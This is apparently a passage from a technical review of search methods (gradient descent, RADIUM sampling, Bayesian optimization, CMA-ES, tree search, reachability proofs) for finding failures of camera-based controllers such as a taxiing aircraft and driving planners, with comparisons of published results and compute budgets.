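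Advice conflicts on how to differentiate simulators that calculate each new state by solving equations in repeated rounds. Dawson and colleagues recommend differentiating the equations rather than the rounds, since differentiating the rounds usually gives poor gradients. Shu and colleagues found that when the solver stops early on a stiff system, the recommended derivative can be nearly at right angles to the true one. In optimization, the two derivatives did about equally well from two rounds on when the same unfinished solver had produced the target. When a fully solved simulation had produced it, the exact derivative of the unfinished solver did better in all 40 tests at up to four rounds. Running more rounds removes the conflict, and the taxiing system avoids it because its equations need no solver.

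### Edges, preprocessing and missing derivatives

An object's edge in an image causes the same difficulty as contact. A pixel is on one side of the edge or the other, so its colour stays the same until the edge crosses it, then changes abruptly. Dawson and colleagues reduced this problem by blurring the scene and rounding its shapes. A trained generator has a derivative everywhere, but the derivative doesn't always guide the search. If a painted dash fades in while the latent code changes by 0.01, the derivative is very large within that interval and close to zero outside it, so a search that starts outside has almost no gradient to follow towards the dash.

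Image preprocessing may block the derivative too. *Off the Rails* (2026) carries gradients through the smooth operations of cropping, stitching and resizing camera images. The original taxiing controller averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box, so the other pixels have a derivative of zero, even if a small increase in brightness would put them among the 16. The generator of Katz and colleagues avoids this by producing the small preprocessed image directly. For steps such as rounding pixel values to whole numbers, a common remedy is to round in the rollout but pass the gradient through unchanged in the backward sweep.

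If part of the loop has no derivative, the tester can estimate one from scores alone:

```
g = (1 / (N σ²)) Σ ( r(z + d_i) - r(z) ) d_i,     d_i drawn from N(0, σ² I)
```

This method estimates the gradient of the score averaged over random changes of size σ, so it also smooths over edges and contacts. It needs many rollouts when the search has many variables. With 40 variables and a roughly linear score, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.45 with ten extra rollouts and about 0.7 with 40.

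A trained model can instead stand in for the missing part. For the taxiing aircraft, a small network could learn to predict the controller's position and heading estimates from the aircraft's state and the two latent code values. It could be trained on single images, without rollouts, and the exact equations of motion would supply the dynamics.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) judged it infeasible to differentiate through a video generator that takes 1.4 GPU-hours to produce a 5.4-second clip. They kept the part of the driving network that plans the path and replaced its camera input with a small trained network that reads the true positions of roads and vehicles. They then optimized another vehicle's acceleration and steering by gradient descent through this stand-in. Finding 50 scenes took about 30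 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 4,300 for a search that rendered every candidate.

About 60% to 67% of the collisions that the stand-in predicted on ordinary driving data also occurred with the real planner, and the stand-in missed over 40% of the real planner's collisions. When the real planners received the scenes found by the search as video, 32 of the 50 scenes for one planner and 26 of the 50 for the other led to a collision. A tester should therefore treat a failure found through a stand-in as a candidate and run it through the real loop.

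This stand-in would not work for latent codes. It takes no image as input, so changing the light or the road markings has no effect on it. Seyam and colleagues justify leaving out the camera by showing that the planner had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of collisions, but a latent-code search looks for the failures that the camera image causes.

Other recent work avoids the need for a differentiable simulator. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable renderers, found that the attacks mainly targeted image classifiers and object detectors. *UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) has since connected such a renderer to a non-differentiable photorealistic simulator, so that an attack can take the simulated surroundings into account. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) tunes a generator of traffic scenes with reinforcement learning,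 which needs only a reward from the simulator. This changes the generator's weights instead of searching its latent codes, and the scenes are layouts of lanes and vehicles, not camera images.

### Fitting the backward sweep into memory

The backward sweep uses intermediate values from every layer of both networks at every step. Storing these values is no problem for 8 by 16 pixel images. But with a diffusion generator that takes 50 denoising steps per image, a 20-step run involves 1,000 passes through a large network, and storing all the intermediate values may be impossible.

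Checkpointing stores only a few values and recomputes the others when the backward sweep reaches them. If the generator doesn't use earlier frames, the vehicle's state and the code at each step are enough to rebuild the image, so the software needs to hold only one image's intermediate values at a time. If those values still take too much memory, the software can also store the partly denoised image after each denoising step and rebuild one denoising pass at a time. Recomputation adds about one forward run in the first case and up to two in the second. If the generator uses features stored from earlier frames, each checkpoint must also include those features.

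*Off the Rails* used a simpler method to fit its attack on a diffusion-based driving planner in memory. It reduced the planner's proposed paths from 100 to four and its denoising to five steps. The attack therefore optimizes against a weaker version of the planner and needs a final test against the full one. A latent-code search that used fewer denoising steps in the generator would also need a final test with the full number of steps, since the same code could produce a different image.

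### Changing decoder codes to raise a planner's cost

The closest published example of gradient descent on generator codes for a robot is from 2022. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, used the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which turns a code into an image much as a GAN generator does. A perception network reads the image and proposes waypoints, and a planner calculates the best controls for following them. The planner solves an optimization problem, but software can differentiate its solution, so the gradient of the plan's cost J reaches the code v:

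```
minimize   -J(v̄) + κ |v - v̄|²
```

Here v̄ is the changed code, and the second term keeps it close to the original. The search took 5 to 15 gradient steps per image. It worked on a planar robot avoiding obstacles, a robot arm reaching for a ball between boxes, and an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane. The codes had 20 numbers for the planar robot and 500 for the other two.

One image produces the waypoints for a whole plan, and the decoder does not generate a new image as the robot moves. The gradient passes from code to image to plan without feedback, so this is not a closed loop in the sense used here. The search therefore can't test whether the controller would recover when given the next image.

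The cost also doesn't reliably indicate danger. On the runway, it measures how hard the network's waypoints are to follow and doesn't take the correct ones into account. In the running example with a constant code of 0.8, the aircraft stops drifting where its estimated position is zero. A planner would have nothing to correct there, so its cost would be close to zero when the aircraft has strayed furthest.

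Agarwal and Chinchali added the images they found to the training data and retrained the perception network. The table shows how much lower the planner's cost was after this retraining than after ordinary data augmentation with random changes to blur, brightness and similar properties.

| Task | Harder or unfamiliar scenes | Images found by the same search |
|---|---|---|
| Planar robot | 33.6% | 49.9% |
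| Robot arm | 29.1% | 36.2% |
| Taxiing aircraft | 36.2% (at night) | 41.7% |

For the planar robot, the number of plans that hit an obstacle fell from 489 to 422 out of 2,200 on harder scenes. These gains suggest that the search found useful training images, but they don't show that it needed gradients to find them, since no comparison used random codes from the same decoder. The aircraft's decoder had also trained on night images, which ordinary augmentation lacked, so part of the improvement at night may come from the decoder.

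### Sampling failures with gradients

Dawson and colleagues (2024) address the tendency of gradient descent to find one failure and stop. Their method, RADIUM, draws samples from a distribution that favours codes that are both likely and harmful. In terms of the robustness score, it is

```
p_fail(z) ∝ p(z) exp( -τ [r(z)]_+ )
```

where p(z) is the ordinary distribution of the codes. The bracket leaves positive scores unchanged and flattens negative ones, so a more severe failure gains little over a mild one. The temperature setting τ rises from 0 to 1 during the search. At first the samples follow the ordinary distribution, and they move towards failures gradually, which makes it less likely that they all end up in the same place.

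The scale of the score strongly affects how many samples are failures. Suppose the running example has independent normal codes with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the score is in metres. Fewer than one sample in ten million from this distribution would be a failure, because harmless runs are far more common. The tester has to multiply the score by about 10 before a typical sample reaches the failure line.

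RADIUM draws its samples with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which takes a gradient step, adds noise and then decides whether to keep the result:

```
z' = z + ε ∇ log p_fail(z) + noise          (noise variance 2ε)

accept z' with probability
   min( 1, p_fail(z') q(z | z') / ( p_fail(z) q(z' | z) ) )
```

Here q(z' | z) is the probability density of proposing z' from z. In the running example, with the score multiplied by 10 and a current code of 0.3, the log-density rises by 48.6 per unit of code. With ε = 0.002, the proposal moves about 0.10 towards the failure line at 0.693, with random variation of about 0.06. After the samples reach the line, they collect around 0.74, just beyond it, and about nine in ten are failures.

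The acceptance step protects against bad derivatives. If an edge in the image produced a slope of 5,000, the proposal would jump to a code of about 10. Such a code is extremely unlikely, so the sampler would reject it and stay at 0.3, whereas plain gradient descent with clipping would go straight to the limit of 0.8.

Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM in 12 simulated environments, with and without cameras. RADIUM also repairs the controller while it searches for failures, and the main result is the repaired controller's failure rate in 1,000 random environments. This is indirect evidence about the search, since better repair may explain part of the gain. In the problems without cameras, such as drone formations in wind and power grids, gradient-based methods did better than gradient-free ones.

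The advantage of gradients was less clear on tasks with cameras. An existing method that uses plain gradient descent did no better than a black-box method, and Dawson and colleagues think edges in the rendered images may be the reason. RADIUM with gradients did better than its gradient-free version on some tasks, which they credit to the acceptance step. The searches varied 4 to 30 numbers per task, which described obstacle positions, wind and the actions of other vehicles. The images came from a simple renderer that they wrote themselves, not from a trained image generator.

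They also measured how long one rollout takes with and without derivatives.

| Camera task | Without derivatives | With derivatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking on a highway | 0.70 s | 1.72 s | 2.5 |
| Crossing an intersection | 2.22 s | 6.65 s | 3.0 |
| Drone, fixed obstacles | 0.39 s | 1.77 s | 4.5 |
| Drone, moving obstacles | 0.39 s | 1.83 s | 4.7 |
| Grasping an object | 0.0045 s | 0.0049 s | 1.1 |

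Dawson and colleagues report that gradients cut the number of iterations by up to half. On the driving and drone tasks, that alone would not make up for the slower rollouts, so gradients would have to find better solutions to be worthwhile. The ratios also suggest that a tester can do without derivatives when the code is short. Estimating the slope by changing one number at a time takes one extra rollout per number. A held two-number code therefore needs three rollouts, which take about as long as one rollout with derivatives. A 40-number code needs 41, and the backward sweep is far faster.

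Their proven upper limit on the number of sampling steps grows with the square of the number of search variables, so going from 20 to 40 variables quadruples it. The proof requires the score to be smooth, and they acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify and fails where rigid objects touch.

A crash that RADIUM found in simulation also happened on hardware, with a one-tenth-scale car. In random trials, the original controller failed in 5 of 20 runs and the repaired one in 1 of 20. That difference could be due to chance, but 1,000 simulated runs showed a similar improvement, from 4.4% to 0.6%. Dawson and colleagues suggest that the sampler's noise helps it avoid narrow failures that exist only because of quirks in the simulator. This may be less reliable with a trained generator, because the artifacts that Katz and colleagues saw came from a whole region near the edge of the code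 range, not from isolated points.

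## How the methods compare on equal budgets

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run all five methods on the same generator codes in closed loop. Julian and colleagues compared tree search only with deep Q-learning, and Dawson and colleagues compared gradient-based with gradient-free searches using a renderer they wrote. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) searches generator codes, but it compares generators rather than optimizers and tests image classifiers. The two nearest comparisons, from 2022 and 2024, searched the movements of other vehicles and the settings of control systems, and neither included tree search.

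### Gradients against black-box search in traffic

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) searched for collisions on 80 driving routes in the CARLA simulator. Each run lasted 20 seconds, or 80 time steps, with one, two or four other vehicles near the tested car. The search chose the steering and acceleration of every other vehicle at every step, so it optimized 160, 320 or 640 values. A collision counted only if the other vehicles stayed on the road and did not hit each other. The controller's input was a drawn overhead map instead of a camera image, which made the whole loop differentiable.

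Every method had 180 seconds per route on the same type of graphics processor. The table combines the three traffic densities, for 240 searches per method. The last column is 180 seconds divided by the time per iteration.

| Search | Searches that found a collision | Time until half had found one | Time per iteration | Iterations in 180 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.7% | 9.7 s | 1.38 s | 130 |
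| Bayesian optimization | 65.0% | 14.3 s | 1.73 s | 104 |
| Greedy random changes (SimBA) | 64.2% | 15.8 s | 1.38 s | 130 |
| CMA-ES | 68.3% | 8.2 s | 1.40 s | 129 |
| Gradient estimated from scores (Bandit-TD) | 29.6% | not reached | 4.43 s | 41 |
| Full gradient | 75.8% | 16.1 s | 3.27 s | 55 |
| Gradient without renderer and controller | 82.5% | 7.8 s | 1.90 s | 95 |

The reduced gradient found collisions in 198 of 240 searches and CMA-ES in 164, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The paper reports this as a 20% improvement, which is relative; the absolute gap is 14 percentage points. The black-box methods are much harder to tell apart. CMA-ES found collisions in four more searches than random search, and Bayesian optimization did slightly worse than random search.

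Random search found a collision in half the cases within about seven iterations, so the methods differ mainly on the harder half. With one other vehicle, the reduced gradient took slightly longer than random search to find collisions in half the cases (10.0 seconds against 9.3). With four other vehicles, it was faster (6.4 seconds against 15.2).

The methods had equal time but ran different numbers of rollouts. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute the full gradient's weaker result to its slower iterations, which is plausible, but they do not report results for both gradients after the same number of iterations. CMA-ES had little chance to adapt. If each iteration was one simulated run, it completed about seven generations at the default population size for 160 variables.

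### Why latent codes can't use the same shortcut

The reduced gradient works in traffic because another vehicle's action affects the distance between the cars in two ways. It changes the distance directly by moving that vehicle, and indirectly by changing what the tested controller sees, which may make the controller steer or brake. Hanselmann and colleagues kept only the direct effect in the gradient. A latent code has only the indirect effect, so the same shortcut would give a derivative of zero for every code, as explained in the section on gradient descent.

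A code search could drop just the feedback path, but this would save little time. To reach the code, the backward sweep has to pass through the controller and most of the generator at every step, which is already most of the computation needed for the derivative with respect to the state. The saving was larger in *KING*, where the reduced gradient added about half a second to a 1.4-second run and the full gradient added 1.9 seconds.

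Hanselmann and colleagues also describe STRIVE, a method that does apply gradient descent to a latent code. However, that code describes another vehicle's path, and STRIVE was not compared with black-box search.

Gradient methods do not always perform best in more recent comparisons. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) compares several searches for making a generative robot policy succeed at pushing a block, all starting from the same 200 initial conditions. Two gradient methods, Adam and L-BFGS, did significantly worse than the paper's own derivative-free search on every score measure. CMA-ES succeeded in 96.0% of cases when unconstrained and 84.5% when confined to a sphere, but the unconstrained version produced the least smooth movements. A comparison on latent codes should therefore apply the same limits to every method. Otherwise, the method that moves furthest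 from realistic codes may score best.

An older test on actual generator codes, though without a vehicle or a closed loop, shows the same danger. In 2020, *Explicit Gradient Learning* searched the 512-number code of a GAN to match the features of a face. CMA-ES matched the positions of the facial features but produced images that the GAN's discriminator rated as unrealistic. A classical gradient method stayed near its starting point.

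### Combining Bayesian optimization with CMA-ES

*BEACON*, by Yancosek and Baheri (2024), combines two of the methods and compares the combination with each method alone. The search starts with random simulations, takes the best few, and computes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across them. The next search region is a box that extends one standard deviation either side of each mean. Bayesian optimization then runs 20 simulations inside this box, and the best five define the next box. If two boxes bring no improvement, the search moves to an unexplored region.

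The tests covered five control systems with 4 to 11 parameters and no cameras. BEACON and plain Bayesian optimization each had budgets of 100 to 500 simulations, with 150 repeats per budget. CMA-ES had no limit. The table gives the share of simulations that ended in failure.

| System | BEACON, 100 / 500 simulations | Bayesian optimization, 100 / 500 simulations | CMA-ES | Simulations used by CMA-ES |
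|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 75.3% / 83.2% | 52.3% / 80.8% | 86.9% | 4,788 |
| Automatic transmission | 75.2% / 74.6% | 52.5% / 85.7% | 83.7% | 4,744 |
| Levitating magnet | 84.7% / 84.4% | 79.7% / 75.1% | 91.9% | 1,157 |
| F-16 autopilot | 89.9% / 86.5% | 77.3% / 81.4% | 53.9% | 6,442 |
| Air-fuel control | 15.4% / 15.5% | 15.5% / 15.0% | 16.9% | 14,363 |

BEACON's clearest advantage is at 100 simulations, where it leads by 23 percentage points on two systems. At 500, plain Bayesian optimization has almost caught up on one of them and is 11 points ahead on the other.

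According to the paper, BEACON comes close to CMA-ES with far fewer simulations, but the unequal budgets make this hard to judge. On the magnet, only about 94 of the 1,157 CMA-ES simulations did not end in failure. Even if all 94 were among the first 500, about 81% of those 500 would have failed, a higher rate than plain Bayesian optimization's and close to BEACON's. The paper's equations for CMA-ES also leave out the evolution paths and measure the variance around the new mean. If the baseline followed these equations, it was closer to the cross-entropy method.

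The share of failing simulations is a poor measure for a failure search because a method that finds one failure and repeats it with tiny changes scores close to 100%. The figures also don't show how long a search took to find its first failure. All three methods got about the same result on air-fuel control, and without a random baseline, it is unclear whether any of them helped.

The choice of search space strongly affects the F-16 results. In *BEACON*, plain Bayesian optimization varied five starting conditions, and the aircraft hit the ground in about four in five simulations. Ramezani and colleagues tested a ground-collision requirement for an F-16 by varying three parameters, and the same basic method found a failure in only 25% of searches of 1,000 simulations each.

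### A fair test

A comparison on generator codes should give every method the same generator, controller, start states, code limits and rule for changing codes between frames. Otherwise, the choice of search variables can affect the results more than the choice of optimizer. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) shows this on a humanoid robot by searching for latent commands to a pretrained controller. One version searched the commands directly, while another proposed joint movements and used derivatives to convert them into commands. With the same optimizer, the second version achieved more of the intended effects in 11 of 12 comparisons. The cross-entropy method, for example, completed one task in seven of ten attempts with joint movements and in none with direct commands.

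Every comparison should include random search, because a sophisticated method can do worse, as Ghosh and colleagues found in 2018 with a single Gaussian process. Failures also have to be rare enough to distinguish the methods. In the running example, any method will find a failure within 500 rollouts if the codes are held constant, while random search practically never will if they are independent. Five control points fall between these extremes and give random search a 34% chance of finding a failure in 500 rollouts, which leaves room for a better method to improve on it.

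The tester should compare the methods on two budgets, one in rollouts and one in computing time. A rollout budget does not count the time that Bayesian optimization spends on its model or that gradient descent spends on its backward pass. Computing time includes both, but it depends on the hardware and software, which may change. The tester should also put the same effort into tuning every method, using systems that are not part of the test.

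Twenty searches per method are too few for close comparisons. If 16 of 20 succeed, the true success rate could be from 56% to 94%. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 60% one takes about 80 searches per method. Using the same start states and initial random codes for all methods reduces that number, because some starts are harder than others.

A comparison of the methods must also include searches that find no failures. The next table shows results for one of the hardest problems that Ramezani and colleagues tested, a car-following system with 40 inputs and a limit of 1,000 simulations. In the last column, each unsuccessful search counts as 1,000 simulations, although finding a failure would have taken more.

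| Method | Successful searches | Average simulations, successful searches only | Average simulations, all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust regions, lower confidence bound | 95% | 717 | 731 |
| Trust regions, random draws from the model | 45% | 620 | 829 |
| Line search | 10% | 620 | 962 |

The method that nearly always finds a failure looks the slowest when only successful searches are counted. A better report would plot the share of searches that have found a failure, once against the number of rollouts used and once against computing time.

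After the first failure, the tester should record how likely each failing code sequence is and how much the failures differ. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) describes a contest between tools that design roads on which a driving agent fails. The organizers ran each tool several times and ranked the tools by variety, measured as how much of a feature map their tests filled. For the running example, the map could be the eight cells of side and time from the section on evolutionary search, so that thousands of near-copies would fill one cell.

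The results should separately list the failures that recur on replay in the reference simulator. Some failures may also not be caused by the images. Hanselmann and colleagues ran their collision scenarios with a rule-based driver that knew every vehicle's true position, and it could not avoid a collision in about 20% of the scenarios with four other vehicles. A search over latent codes can make the same check by giving the control law the true state. In the running example, the aircraft then stays on the centreline, so the images cause every failure. If start states also vary, some of them may make failure unavoidable whatever the images show.

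### Using proofs to measure what a search missed

On a small system, set-based verification, the kind of safety proof Katz and colleagues computed for the taxiing aircraft, can show how much a search could have missed. It computes a region that contains every possible outcome, but usually also some that can't occur. The system is therefore safe if the region avoids the unsafe states, but an overlap doesn't establish whether the system can fail.

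Cai and colleagues reduced the excess by joining several steps of the loop into one large network before computing the region. On the braking system, they proved none of the 10,000 cells safe when analysing one step at a time, 384 when joining two steps and 2,669 when joining three. Their simulations had found collisions in another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. The simulations therefore found at least 47% of the unsafe cells, even if every undecided cell was unsafe.

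The bound was much tighter when the controller acted less often, because fewer steps meant less accumulated error.

| Controller actions per second | Unsafe cells found by simulation | Undecided cells | Share of unsafe cells found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 3,868 | at least 47% |
| 10 | about 3,520 | about 740 | at least 83% |
| 5 | about 3,615 | about 350 | at least 91% |

The true share at 20 actions per second is nearly 100%, because the later proof by Akinwande and colleagues left only one unsafe cell that the simulations had missed. That proof took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. For the colour version of the braking system, which uses a different generator, 1,825 cells remain unresolved, and the analysis has not yet reached 1,822 of them.

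This benchmark can test other search methods, but only with a smaller budget than the original, because random search misses almost nothing with 5,000 simulations per cell. The tester could allow 20 rollouts per unsafe cell and count the cells in which each method finds a collision. A failure reported in a cell proven safe would indicate a software fault or a rounding error. Akinwande and colleagues guard against rounding errors by recalculating each failing run in higher-precision arithmetic.

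Verification and search must allow the same code sequences. Verification normally lets the code change freely at every step, so a search that holds the code constant can miss failures that require it to change. In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues kept the sun's altitude constant within each training run, but their analysis lets it change 20 times a second. Some of the 3,498 unsafe cells may therefore depend on abrupt changes in the sun's altitude.

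Proofs can also show how severe a failure can get. In the running example, no code sequence can score below -0.54, so a search that stops at -0.20 is 0.34 m short of the worst case. For the original taxiing system, the computed region gives a limit on how far the aircraft can end up from the centreline. If the worst run found falls short of that limit, the search may have missed something, or the region may be too large. The older method's final region covered 661 cells, and the tighter method's covered 240.

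Tests on other small systems would be useful because the braking results depend heavily on the starting distance and speed. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) covers a pole on a cart, a car on a hill, a pendulum and a braking vehicle. It includes a GAN camera with a two-number code and runs of 20 steps. A tester could fix each system's start state and narrow the code range until random sampling rarely finds a failure.

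### The methods side by side

The table summarizes how the methods work and their reported results. It is not a ranking, and most of the evidence comes from searches over something other than generator codes.

| Method | Search variables | Computation per rollout | Parallel use | Needs derivatives | Needs saved states | Variety of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any number, if failures are common | Simulation only | All rollouts | No | No | Matches how often they occur |
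| Bayesian optimization | About 10; has worked on 40 with trust regions | Simulation plus model fitting | One rollout or small batches | No | No | Depends on how much it explores |
| Evolutionary search | Tens, fewer with control points | Simulation only | One generation | No | No | High if it keeps an archive |
| CMA-ES | About 10 within 500 rollouts; adapts slowly at 40 | Simulation only | One generation | No | No | Usually one group per run |
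| Monte Carlo tree search | A few branching points with a few choices each | Less if it can resume partway | Mainly the random continuations | No | Helpful; replay also works | Several branches, but most rollouts go to the best |
| Gradient descent | Hundreds or more | 2.5 to 4.7 times as long in driving and drone tests with cameras | Separate starts | Yes | Only for the backward sweep | One failure per start |

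### Working out a budget

Suppose a search has a budget of 500 rollouts of 20 frames each, and everything except generating the frames takes negligible time. At 50 milliseconds per frame, one rollout takes one second and the search takes 500 seconds. At two seconds per frame, one rollout takes 40 seconds and the search takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

The calculation below assumes that Bayesian optimization needs one second per rollout to update its model and choose the next codes. Tree search resumes from saved states that are, on average, five steps into the run. CMA-ES runs 33 generations of 15 rollouts each on 15 processors. Gradient descent takes three times as long per rollout, so it makes 16 steps from each of ten starts, using ten processors.

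| Search | 50 ms per frame | 2 s per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one rollout at a time | 500 s | 5.6 hours |
| Bayesian optimization | 1,000 s | 5.7 hours |
| Tree search | 375 s | 4.2 hours |
| CMA-ES in parallel | 33 s | 22 minutes |
| Gradient descent in parallel | 48 s | 32 minutes |

With the fast generator, Bayesian optimization spends half its time fitting its model, so it has to do better with 500 rollouts than random search does with the 1,000 it could run in the same total time. With the slow generator, the same model fitting adds only 2.5% to the running time, which gives random search 12 extra rollouts. A method can therefore win on a slow generator and lose on a fast one even if it chooses the same codes.

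Parallel processors matter more than any of these differences when the generator is slow, but they do not reduce the total computation, and they help random search as much as they help CMA-ES. Plain Bayesian optimization cannot use them unless the tester changes it to choose several codes at once.

The two generator speeds differ by a factor of 40. *ZYT-World* (ZYT AI Team, 2026) reports cutting the number of denoising steps by the same factor, from 40 to one, in a generator that produces seven camera views for driving tests. The one-step version keeps more than 90% of the original's score on two measures of image similarity. If time were proportional to the number of steps, a tester could run all 500 rollouts on the fast version in 500 seconds and repeat the 20 worst on the original in another 800. The whole search would take about 22 minutes instead of five and a half hours.

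The saving is worthwhile only if enough failures still occur when the generator changes. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a suitable way to test this, although for a different purpose. It compares a real-time generator with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, keeping the driving controller, traffic, physics and start state the same, so any difference between the runs comes from the images.
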